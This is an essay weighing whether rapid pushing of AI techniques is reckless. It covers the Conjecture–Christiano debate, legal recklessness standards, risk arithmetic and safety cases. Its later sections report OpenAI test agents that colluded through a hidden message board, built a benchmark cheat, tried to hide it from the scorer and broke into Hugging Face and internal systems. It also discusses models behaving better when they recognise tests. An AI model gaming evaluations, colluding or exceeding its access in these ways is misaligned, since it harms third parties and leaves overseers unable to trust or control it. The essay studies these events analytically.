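# Is it reckless to push current AI techniques to their limit as fast as possible? The argument and its strongest rebuttals

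## Where the argument comes from, and the terms it uses

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, including human extinction. Companies have kept getting more ability from the methods behind today's leading models by pushing them further. People who fear where this leads have long disagreed about whether to develop everything those methods can produce now or leave some of it undeveloped. The word "reckless" comes from *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 blog post by the AI safety company Conjecture. Conjecture argued that it is "simply reckless" to extract "all the capabilities juice" from current techniques as soon as possible, because there is no good theory of which capabilities are safe with which model.

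Conjecture's post was a reply to people who work full time on the dangers of AI, above all Paul Christiano. Three weeks earlier, in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) had defended his part in developing a training method that made language models far more useful. Both sides took the risk of catastrophe seriously, but they disagreed about what a worried person should do at work.

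Most of the dispute concerns capability and alignment. Capability is what an AI system can do when someone uses it well, whether or not anyone wants it done. Alignment is making a system reliably try to do what its developers and users intend. For example, being able to break into a computer network is a capability, and whether a model would do so unasked is a matter of alignment. Both sides worried most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, because people might be unable to stop or correct such a system if its aims were wrong.

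### What current techniques are, and how capability hides in them

The first stage of training a language model is pretraining. Developers use an enormous body of text to adjust the billions of numbers in a neural network, called weights, until the network is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The result is a base model. It has learned a great deal of grammar, fact and computer code, but it only continues text. It may well respond to a question with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web.

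Scaling means using the same techniques with a bigger network, more text and more computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had much the same design as GPT-2 (2019) but was more than a hundred times larger. It could learn a task such as translation from a few examples in the request, which GPT-2 did poorly.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a stage of training that follows pretraining. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. A familiar example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. RLHF helped turn a system that continued text into one that answers questions, declines some requests and keeps to the subject. Developers can achieve part of this effect with simpler methods, such as training the model to imitate good answers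 that people have written. Christiano and his critics disagreed about how much RLHF adds to those methods.

Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Suppose someone asks for the price of 17 chairs at 24 dollars each with an eighth off. If the model has to answer immediately, it must get the whole calculation right before it produces the first digit. With chain of thought, it can write that 17 times 24 is 408 and that an eighth of 408 is 51, then read those results back and subtract to get 357. At first this took only a request to work step by step, but developers later trained models to do it.

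Agent tools are software that passes a model's output to another program, such as a search engine or a computer's command line, and feeds the result back to the model. With these tools, a model asked for code can run its first draft, read the error message and try again, whereas without them it can only return the first draft.

Only scaling requires a new pretraining run. Step-by-step prompts and tools leave the weights unchanged. RLHF does change them, but it starts from the finished base model, and for the models of 2023 it used a small fraction of the computing power used in pretraining. The gains also build on each other, since a model that reasons in writing can plan which tool to use and identify results that look wrong. So a base model finished in spring may do much more by autumn without further pretraining. Drawing out what a model can already do, to measure it or to use it, is called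 elicitation. These gains are also why Conjecture worried less about any single model than about a future model "plus a bunch of other stuff".

An overhang is capability that people could already get from existing models, methods or hardware but have not yet. Conjecture's example was chain of thought. According to Conjecture, for a few years the technique was known only to a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on language models. Once it became public, laboratories began training models to use it. Conjecture thought the delay was good and claimed that it had slowed progress "drastically".

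Christiano disputed nearly all of this in the comments under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* on the forum LessWrong. He thought chain of thought caught on at about the time models became capable enough to benefit from it, and that anyone who wanted a model to do mathematics would have tried it. He estimated that any delay would have had close to zero effect on when powerful AI arrives. Conjecture answered that several sources told the AI Dungeon story, and that Google had since used the method in training PaLM, its strongest model at the time. The story may well be right about who found the method first, but that would not show that the laboratories lost much time by not hearing of it. Neither side had measured the lost time, and even with hindsight the two informed parties could not agree on how large this overhang had been.

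The word covers more than neglected tricks. Christiano also had in mind a gap in what people believe. If they underestimate AI for longer, they will increase their efforts more suddenly when they find out. He included money too, since holding down spending on large training runs today leaves more room for it to jump later. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had made a similar point about computing power and more efficient algorithms, both of which can build up while nobody makes full use of them.

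Conjecture's wording is loose in a way that matters later. The argument it attacked was about extracting capability from "existing AI systems", but its sentence containing "reckless" is about "current techniques". Both phrases cover better prompts, more fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and more tools for models already built, but "current techniques" also covers building the next, larger model with the same methods. Conjecture thought the difference was minor because it saw no clear line between clearing an overhang and discovering a new capability. Frontier companies, which build the most capable models of the day, improve their existing models while building larger ones, so the broader wording describes them better.

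### The exchange of early 2023

Christiano published his post on 25 January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out. He was first author of the 2017 paper on RLHF, as *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* mentions, and he worked on the method at OpenAI until the start of 2021, when he left to return to theory. By the time of his post, some in the safety community held that RLHF had brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more useful and more profitable. That would mean Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, had contributed to the danger he was trying to prevent.

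Christiano defended the work. He argued that researchers can hardly make progress on harder alignment problems until someone has tried the basic solutions in practice and seen where they fail. He thought RLHF had little effect on the industry's income at that point, and that others would have developed it anyway by the time it had a large effect. He also argued that avoiding it would leave an overhang, with slower progress for a while and a more abrupt change afterwards. He did not claim that all RLHF research was good, or that improving RLHF was the same as alignment. He thought each project still needed an argument that it addressed an important failure.

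Conjecture replied on 15 February. Its founder and chief executive, Connor Leahy, had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, which builds language models and releases them openly, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, so he had first-hand experience of spreading AI capabilities. Conjecture had an "infohazard policy", a set of rules for handling findings that could do harm if they spread. Such restraint achieves little if other safety researchers publish the same ideas and see nothing wrong with doing so, so the company had a practical reason to care how they reasoned.

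Conjecture singled out two "dangerous arguments". The first is that work which pushes capabilities does little harm if others would do it shortly afterwards. Conjecture objected that what is obvious to one researcher is often not obvious to the rest of the field, that a small step taken early can have large effects later, and that the small steps would add up if every alignment researcher used this excuse. The second argument, about overhangs, is that people should extract as much as they can now so that nobody is surprised later. Conjecture answered that clearing an overhang itself speeds up progress, and compared each advance to the roll of a die. It also asked for a much higher standard of proof from anyone who advances capabilities for the sake of alignment, because money and prestige already favour capabilities and a single group can go ahead without asking the others. A footnote praised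 Christiano and Shah for setting out their positions in public.

Both men replied in the comments. Shah asked for equations with numbers in them. He also pointed out that the "others would do it" argument is only that advancing capabilities does little harm, so nobody could use it to defend capability work that had no other purpose. He wrote that the claimed incentive to work on capabilities did not match his experience at DeepMind or at CHAI, a university centre for AI safety where he had worked before. He had a stake here too, since Conjecture's suspicion applied most naturally to safety researchers employed by the companies accelerating AI.

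Christiano offered calculations, including an estimate of how much of the time lost now would be regained later, but his conclusions were milder than Conjecture's post suggests. In the comments under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, he wrote that people who care about existential safety should generally want AI to arrive more slowly and smoothly, and that faster progress was by then probably harmful on balance, though less harmful than it looked. He thought OpenAI's work was probably bad for safety overall. He was uneasy about Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, but expected its effect to be good.

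Conjecture then said that it objected mainly to deliberately pushing capabilities with alignment as the justification, and that it worried less about the side effects of ordinary safety research. But RLHF, the post's opening example, looks much more like a side effect, because Christiano developed it as a step towards alignment and the commercial value came with it. The post's argument is stronger against a company that builds the most powerful model it can and justifies this by saying it will help safety research.

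### Three claims that are easy to confuse

In its post, Conjecture argues that people who fear AGI should not speed up its development themselves. This is a narrower claim than saying AGI should be built more slowly or not at all. The argument is meant for people who put the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI above 10 percent. It concerns public progress and allows exceptions when the case for them is overwhelming.

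Katja Grace, a researcher at the organisation AI Impacts, had drawn part of this distinction two months before in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She thought the people around her who worried about AI were happy to say that one should not actively speed it up, but hardly ever considered actively slowing it down. For her, slowing down included a general fall in funding, a shift of effort towards less dangerous work, and a halt to some kinds of system until there is strong confidence that they are safe. If that confidence never comes, the halt becomes a permanent ban, so the line between building slowly and not building is less sharp than it sounds.

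The claims need different evidence. Someone who says AGI should never be built has to show that no amount of preparation would make it worth the risk. Someone who says it should be built more slowly has to show that a slowdown is feasible and that people would use the extra time well. Whether a person or company should avoid speeding it up depends on how much their work changes the date and what good it does in the meantime. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. Christiano, for example, wanted AGI to arrive more slowly but still thought that one company that hastened it was probably doing more good than harm.

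Conjecture itself blurred the line between opposing a slowdown and supporting acceleration. Its footnote quotes Shah as an example of the arguments for advancing capabilities, but the quoted passage gives a reason to be sceptical of actively slowing AI down. By 2026 the public debate had moved on to whether everyone should build more slowly. An argument about how a few hundred worried researchers should act does not settle that question, although much of the reasoning carries over.

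People who defend faster work, or object to slower work, have five main replies. Grace had collected early versions of most of them by December 2022.

- Others would soon do the same work anyway, so one developer's restraint changes very little.
- Faster progress now uses up the overhang and makes progress slower later, when time for safety work is worth more.
- Researchers learn how to make powerful systems safe by building such systems and studying them.
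- If careful developers hold back, less careful companies or rival countries will get there first.
- Waiting has costs of its own, among them the people whom advanced AI might have saved and the other catastrophes it might have helped to prevent.

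## What "reckless" means, and the premises of the argument

Conjecture never defined "reckless", and the word can mean several things. Taking an enormous risk is not always reckless, and neither is causing terrible harm through inattention. Criminal lawyers have to distinguish these cases, so their definition is a useful model here, although nobody in this dispute accused anyone of a crime.

### Recklessness, negligence and justified risk

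The best-known American definition of recklessness is in the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for states to copy or adapt. Under section 2.02(2)(c), which Open Casebook reprints, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that his conduct will cause harm. Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act in his situation, given the purpose of his conduct and what he knows. According to *Attempt, Reckless Homicide, and Design* (2007), a law review article, this is the most common wording in American law on reckless homicide. The Illinois statute, *720 ILCS 5/4-6*, is nearly the same but refers to a reasonable person instead of a law-abiding one.

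A criminal law textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong splits the definition into two tests. The subjective test is whether the person actually knew about the risk. Under the objective test, the risk was unjustifiable if a reasonable person would not have taken it, even if the defendant believed he had a good reason.

Negligence involves the same kind of risk, but the person fails to notice it when he should have. A driver who ignores weeks of grinding noises and never realises that his brakes are failing is negligent. If a mechanic tells him the brakes may fail and he takes a mountain road anyway, he is reckless. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains that state's version of the rule, ranks negligence as the least blameworthy of the four guilty states of mind, because the person created the danger without intending or noticing it.

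The same commentary quotes the Code's drafters on a surgeon who knows his operation will very probably kill the patient. He isn't reckless, because he reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. A test pilot's case is slightly different because she takes most of the risk herself, has agreed to it, and finds faults before any passengers board. The same flight over a crowded city would be much harder to defend, because the people below haven't agreed to the risk and she could learn just as much over a desert.

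The drafters admitted that after weighing the size of the risk, the purpose and the circumstances, a jury still has to decide without a formula whether to condemn the conduct. So the definition identifies what someone who accuses an AI developer of recklessness has to prove, but it can't establish by itself that the developer is reckless.

### A developer that thinks itself the safest

A company's leaders might accept that AI could kill everyone and still build more powerful models because they believe they are more careful than their competitors. Their customers have accepted some terms of service, but the same catastrophe would also kill billions of people who have not agreed to anything.

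It is fairly easy to show that such a company knows about the risk. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with many leading researchers, signed a one-sentence statement that put "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). A developer who sincerely thought the danger was imaginary would be negligent at worst. A developer might also admit that AI in general is dangerous but deny that its next model is, though the strength of that defence depends on how well the developer can tell which models are safe.

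Whether the risk is substantial depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a 15 percent chance of catastrophe in its model of two competing states. The figure comes from surveys of experts about the transition to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. According to the paper, these surveys are subject to significant model uncertainty, and nobody can check such an estimate against past cases. But no aviation authority would approve an airliner with a 1 percent chance of crashing on each flight, and here all of humanity would be at risk. Someone who accepts Conjecture's starting point, a chance above 10 percent, has already accepted that the risk is substantial.

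That leaves justification, which a company can't establish just by being the safest developer. The standard is what a reasonable person would do, and that may be far better than what competitors do. If every haulage firm in a town skips its brake checks, the firm that skips the fewest can still be reckless. The company has to argue that its work reduces the total danger, perhaps by displacing a worse developer. That would be something like the surgeon's defence, but the surgeon's patient has usually consented, stands to gain personally and has no safer option. The people whom AI endangers might share in its benefits, but they haven't consented, and the two sides disagree about whether a safer option exists.

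The Code contains a general defence for people who do harm to prevent a greater one. Under section 3.02(2), someone facing a charge for which recklessness is enough loses that defence if he recklessly brought about the emergency or recklessly misjudged the need to act. By the same reasoning, a company that helped start a race can't justify its speed simply by blaming competition. Its confidence in its own care also needs outside support, because several companies may each believe they are the most careful and at most one of them is right.

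### The six premises

To show that pushing current techniques to their limit as fast as possible is reckless in this sense, someone has to establish six things.

1. Current techniques could yield capabilities that cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody can say beforehand at which point they will.
3. Each advance adds to the risk.
4. More time before an advance would lower its risk.
5. A slower course is available at an acceptable cost.
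6. Developers know all this.

Conjecture stated the first three premises more or less openly. Ignorance about where the danger begins (premise 2) does not excuse anyone who knows that there is danger. A man who fires a rifle into a dark house is reckless because he doesn't know whether anyone is home. The developers' position is much stronger if testing now lets them see the danger coming, which is a factual question.

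Premises 4 and 5 make the risk unjustifiable. If waiting would achieve nothing, or would do more harm than it prevented, a developer could be in the surgeon's position, taking a terrible risk because the alternatives are no better.

People who say that others would soon do the same work dispute premise 3. They think an advance that would have arrived next month anyway adds hardly any risk by arriving today. People who expect faster progress now to mean slower progress later dispute premise 4, at least for the present, because they would rather have the extra time later. Researchers who argue that they have to build powerful systems to learn how to make them safe also dispute premise 4, because they think much of the time spent waiting is wasted.

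The worry about less careful developers concerns premise 5, because a slower course that hands control to someone worse does unacceptable harm. The argument about the people whom advanced AI might have saved also concerns premise 5. People who fear AI can make any of these five replies, since none requires denying that current techniques could be catastrophic. People who think the techniques will stop improving before they become dangerous reject premise 1 and don't need the other replies.

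The reply that others would do it anyway also depends on whether risks from different developers add up. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) examines this with a game in which two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to speed up building their successors. Starting is worth 1 to the developer that does it and nothing to the other, and it does expected damage *r* to both.

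Suppose the damage adds up and *r* is 3/4. Each developer then gains 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 by starting, whatever the other does. But if both start, each suffers twice the damage and ends up at 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, whereas both would have had 0 if neither had started. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. A developer that starts because the other will start anyway still adds to the damage for everyone.

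Now suppose the second developer adds no damage, and *r* is 3/2. Once one developer has started, the other has already lost 3/2 and can reduce its loss to 1/2 by joining in, so "they will do it anyway" is a good reason to start. Both still end up worse off than the 0 they would have had if neither had started, and neither could gain by starting alone. The paper describes the assumption of no added damage as extreme. It could be roughly right if the danger lies in the technology itself, so that the process would be either disastrous or harmless no matter who ran it. But if the danger comes from faults in particular models, two developers running the process separately create two chances of disaster.

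### What slower rolls of the die would change

In Conjecture's comparison, the die that people roll with each advance becomes more heavily weighted against us as capabilities improve. Some simple arithmetic shows what this implies about speed. Suppose five advances carry risks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent. The numbers are only for illustration. The world has to survive all five, so its chance of doing so is

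0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86,

which leaves a total risk of about 14 percent.

The total risk is 14 percent whether the five rolls happen in one year or over twenty. Rolling more slowly helps only if people use the time to make each advance safer. If they halve the risk of each one, the chance of survival becomes 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.985 × 0.98 × 0.975, or about 0.93, and the total risk falls to about 7 percent.

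The case against speed depends on premise 4, that more time would lower the risk, but Conjecture never stated this premise. The closest it came was calling the first "lethal" AGI a "hard deadline for us to solve alignment", which assumes that people would use the time before the deadline to get closer to a solution. Many readers in the safety community would have assumed the same, but the replies about overhangs and about learning from powerful systems are arguments against this assumption.

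Conjecture objected both to extracting all the capability from current techniques and to doing it as soon as possible. In the die analogy, stopping short of the limit lowers the total risk, but delay alone does not. If developers make the first four advances and never make the fifth, the total risk falls to about 10 percent, even if nobody learns anything in the meantime. If someone makes the fifth advance ten years later with the same die, the total risk returns to 14 percent.

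The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished step risk, which comes from moving to a new situation, from state risk, which builds up for as long as a situation lasts. Asteroids are a state risk because the chance of a large strike grows with every year that people do nothing to prevent one. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, and the total danger of such a step does not generally depend on how long the step takes.

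Waiting carries state risk, however. Existing models stay in use for longer, and unrelated disasters such as a nuclear war have more time to happen. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of his book, Bostrom thought the risks of remaining in a world without advanced AI were low compared with the risk of the step. But even a modest state risk changes the calculation. The last two rows below assume that each of the five waits adds a 1 percent state risk.

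| Course | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Five advances at any speed, nothing learned | 14% |
| Four advances, then a permanent stop | 10% |
| Five slower advances, each risk halved | 7% |
| Five slower advances, each risk halved, 1% added by each wait | 12% |
| Five slower advances, nothing learned, 1% added by each wait | 18% |

In the last row, going slowly is worse than going fast. With these numbers, the added time has to cut the risk of each advance by about a third for going slowly to do as well as going fast.

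*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models both kinds of risk in more detail. An AI company divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Slowing down leaves the step risk unchanged and adds months of state risk. Only what safety researchers learn can reduce either. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe in his scenario is 75 percent. Under one of the slower plans, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path some months late. Computing power has grown by then, so capability research needs a smaller share of it, and everything left over goes to safety. This plan lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent.

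That 8 percent depends on safety research being reasonably productive. The plan has to keep the monthly risk under a fixed ceiling without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. To meet the ceiling, safety researchers must cut the danger of the final model by a factor of about 57, or nearly six halvings. Gan assumes that each halving takes 2.9 months when all the computing power goes to safety, so the work needs at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were only half as productive as he assumes, no plan could meet the ceiling in time.

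The 75 percent and the productivity figure come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. As Gan himself says, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. So his model gives an idea of how much depends on premise 4, but it is not evidence that the premise is true.

The die analogy is misleading in one respect. Each roll is independent of the last, but developers can study one model before they build the next, which is one way that time might lower the risk. Premise 2 suggests something more like walking towards a cliff in fog. After four safe steps, the walker may still know very little about the fifth. Walking more slowly helps only if the walker stops to feel the ground ahead.

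### Whether arguments for speed should meet a higher standard

Conjecture defended its demand for an overwhelming case by comparing work that advances capabilities to stealing. Nearly everyone accepts that theft is sometimes necessary, but they expect much better evidence for it than for an ordinary act.

This comparison works only if people already agree that speeding up AI is bad, as they do about theft, which has an obvious victim. But Christiano thought that some advances use up an overhang and so recover part of the time they take away. He may have been wrong about how much, but that has to be argued. Calling acceleration "obviously bad" and then demanding overwhelming evidence from anyone who disagrees assumes part of the answer.

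The law on recklessness doesn't support Conjecture here either. Since "unjustifiable" is part of the definition, a prosecutor has to prove it, and the accused gets the benefit of the doubt. Courts have this rule because punishing an innocent person is a grave wrong. A company deciding whether to put other people's lives at risk is more like a drug manufacturer than a defendant. The manufacturer has to show regulators that a medicine is safe before selling it. That rule seems the better model when nobody could undo the harm and the people harmed never agreed to it. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers, even without the comparison with theft.

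Conjecture had a more persuasive point about motives. People in AI can gain money and prestige by going faster, so they have a reason to look for arguments for speed. With so many clever people looking, some will find plausible arguments whether or not going faster is wise, so a plausible argument for speed is weaker evidence than it seems.

Shah thought this described the wrong people. Conjecture was addressing alignment researchers, and in the comments he predicted that many of them feel quite different pressures. He expected them to be uncomfortable contributing to something that could end humanity, to have friends and colleagues who respect safety work and disapprove of capability work, and in many cases to prefer philosophy or mathematics to the messy engineering that makes models stronger. He also expected them to want to do something important, but conceded that this could lead a person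 to either kind of work. He said social pressure and the wish to do something meaningful affected him most.

He was answering a commenter who had joined OpenAI and did feel the pull towards capabilities. The commenter wrote that funding was easier to get there and that the work had higher status in the wider world. The commenter also badly wanted to be wrong about the chance of catastrophe, and spent a lot of willpower trying not to let that wish affect the conclusion.

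Shah also doubted that people had put more effort into arguments for speed than into arguments for restraint. The only arguments for speed he could think of that were aimed at safety researchers were a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment of his own and one short post by someone else. The arguments for restraint included Grace's long essay and a LessWrong category of posts about restraining AI development. Conjecture answered that safety researchers are part of the wider world, care about status and often work for the companies that build AI. Shah replied that they listen to their own community far more than to outsiders. He pointed out that they believe the chance of catastrophe is above 10 percent, which most other people think is silly.

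Neither side had any data, and each was describing the places it knew. Shah is convincing about a researcher choosing between safety projects, but much less so about an executive whose company needs a stronger model to sell next year, and the executive's decisions probably matter more. If incentives are a reason to discount an argument, though, that should also apply to people whose friends all favour caution, since they have a reason to find caution persuasive.

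Conjecture's last reason for a higher standard was that one group can advance capabilities without asking the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this can go wrong even when everyone means well. Suppose several people could each publish a discovery, all of them care only about the common good, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether publishing would help. It takes only one of them to make the discovery public, so the decision falls to whoever has the most optimistic estimate, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

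In the model, each estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so that publishing would do harm, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person would then wrongly judge publishing worthwhile about 16 percent of the time. With four people judging independently, the chance that none makes this mistake is 0.84⁴, or about one half. So the harmful discovery is published about half the time, even though nobody is careless or selfish.

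Bostrom and colleagues also described a real case that resembles the AI dispute. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

The model fits the publication of a trick such as chain of thought quite well, since one person can release it and nobody can take it back. It fits the training of a frontier model less well, because Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of the action doesn't depend on who takes it, and a company that claims to be safer than its competitors denies this. The errors may not be independent either, since safety researchers read the same posts and talk to each other.

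The curse can also work in reverse. If any one member of a group can block something good, the most pessimistic member decides. This matters less in AI, because one laboratory can advance the frontier alone but can't hold it back alone, so the model supports Conjecture's position on this point.

The usual remedy is for people to defer somewhat to the group. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history gives this mixed support, since much progress came from people who went ahead when most of their contemporaries disapproved. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, adds examples such as Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and concludes that advocates of caution should argue from specific harms instead of a general rule against acting alone. One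 commenter objected that past inventors mostly affected when things happened, because if one person had not invented the machine gun, another would have done so slightly later. An invention that ends human history, the commenter argued, leaves nobody to correct the mistake.

Even where the curse applies, it does not justify Conjecture's demand for an overwhelming case. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much more cautious each person should be if everyone followed the same rule and actions were as likely to be good as bad. With two people, each should act only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54 times the typical error. With four people, the estimate should exceed the typical error itself. This is much stricter than acting on any estimate above zero, but a good argument can meet it.

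Judging whether an argument meets the burden of proof also requires an estimate of the benefit. This was Shah's complaint about the whole approach. When the commenter from OpenAI wrote that most attempts to close an overhang do more harm than good and deserve extra scrutiny, Shah wanted to know why that was true. He wished people would argue for the claim instead of asserting it and then talking about burdens of proof. A strict burden of proof can decide a close case, but to know whether a case is close, someone still has to estimate how much earlier an advance brings the danger and how much safety it adds.

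## Does anyone know in advance which capabilities are safe?

The argument's second premise is that nobody can say in advance at what point current techniques will become catastrophic. Companies implicitly dispute this whenever they train or release a model, since they would be unlikely to proceed if they expected a disaster. Their confidence can come from a theory that predicts how a model will behave, tests of the model once it exists, or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given use.

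### What theory, tests and safety cases could show

Bridge engineers can use theory to calculate what load a span will bear before it is built, even if nobody has built one like it. With an alignment theory, developers could similarly use the training data, the size of the network and the behaviour that training rewards to predict what the finished model could do and what it would do unasked. Even a good theory can leave something out. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940 in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had calculated the steady push of the wind but not the twisting that it set off.

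Nobody has such a theory for AI. Developers can forecast fairly well how much better a larger network will get at predicting text, but they can't tell from that which new abilities will come with the improvement, let alone how the model will use them. OpenAI admits in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training. It relies heavily on sealing models off from the internet and watching what they do.

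A developer can test a model without a theory, by giving it many tasks and counting how often it does something bad. Suppose it behaves well in 1,000 independent tests. If it misbehaved in 3 of every 1,000 such cases, the chance of a clean record would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So the developer can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 3 in 1,000. A model that handles a million requests a day could still misbehave in nearly 3,000 of them. More tests without a failure would lower this upper limit, but it applies only to situations like the ones tested, and users will produce others.

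A safety case is meant to show all the reasoning behind a claim that a system is safe. Safety-critical industries have used them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to training as well as release, so a developer should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to build.

For example, someone might argue that a nuclear reactor can't overheat because two cooling systems would have to fail at once, then give the failure record of each. For an AI model, the argument might be that it lacks the skill to do serious damage, or that it has the skill but can't get out of its enclosure. The evidence still has to come from tests and whatever theory exists, but a safety case lets critics see which step everything depends on. It fails if its writers overlook a danger or a link between safeguards, such as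 a power supply that both cooling systems share.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. The agents were OpenAI models using software tools, and no human had told them to attack anyone. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and switched off some of the safeguards that protect its customers so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

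The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them, and some may have no known solution. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

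*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation that three outsiders carried out over six days at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. METR's copy of the report (METR, 2026) gives the number of agents on the unsanctioned message board as roughly 1,200.

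Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, says that the agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked on every task. But they had read the published description of the test and concluded that the automatic scorer would fail them if it detected the cheating, so they spent days trying to disguise it and find out how the scorer worked. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often for that reason. But OpenAI used its own version of the scorer, which didn't check how an agent had found the answer, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

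The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also attacked OpenAI's internal network and had gained full control of a research cluster by 19 July. The attacks did not affect customers' data or OpenAI's products. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a safety check before release would not have covered it. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol.

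In its report, OpenAI calls this an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. Even if the combination was rare, the tendency to look for unintended ways to finish tasks came from the ordinary use of current techniques. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings for such ways, and that the training had in some cases rewarded it for doing so.

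People had predicted this in broad terms for years. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns its reward in a way its trainers didn't intend. OpenAI's example, from a decade earlier, is a boat in a racing game that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. Knowing about reward hacking gave OpenAI a reason to build carefully, but nobody could have worked out from it that separate agents would organise an attack on another company that July.

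OpenAI also had much more specific warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal system, but the leaders handling the problem didn't realise that the agents were cooperating. Tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

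A defender of the company could find this reassuring, because it suggests that people failed to use knowledge and safeguards that already existed. OpenAI later found that its production settings could make models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. It also says its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so that result probably overstates how well they work in general.

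A hundredfold reduction might also be too little when agents can recruit each other. In July, 700 of 1,200 agents joined the attack. As a rough illustration, a hundredth of that rate would still be 7 agents, and a single agent started the July message board. The outside investigators couldn't determine how well the safeguards work, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published, so we have only the company's word for its figures.

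Relying on testing is also risky, because this harm happened during a test. OpenAI had to remove safeguards to find out what its models could do, and it relied on a sandbox to contain them while it measured their ability to get out. The company now calls the incident a "warning shot", so it can hardly claim later that it was unaware of the risk.

### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen once sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution until the test was over. A language model can behave differently during a test without any such software. It may detect that a situation looks artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

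In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that the rate of evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it may be being tested, rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. They had also trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop acting covertly, for instance by secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of covert behaviour in tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But they found evidence that models behave better when they think someone is testing them, and they couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

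Suppose a model would misbehave in 5 percent of real cases but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6 percent of tests, the level that Apollo and OpenAI found, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 4 percent, which is close enough to be useful. If it recognises 90 percent of them, the developer will measure 0.5 percent and may conclude that the model is ten times safer than it is. This is worrying because more capable models are likely to be better at spotting tests. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

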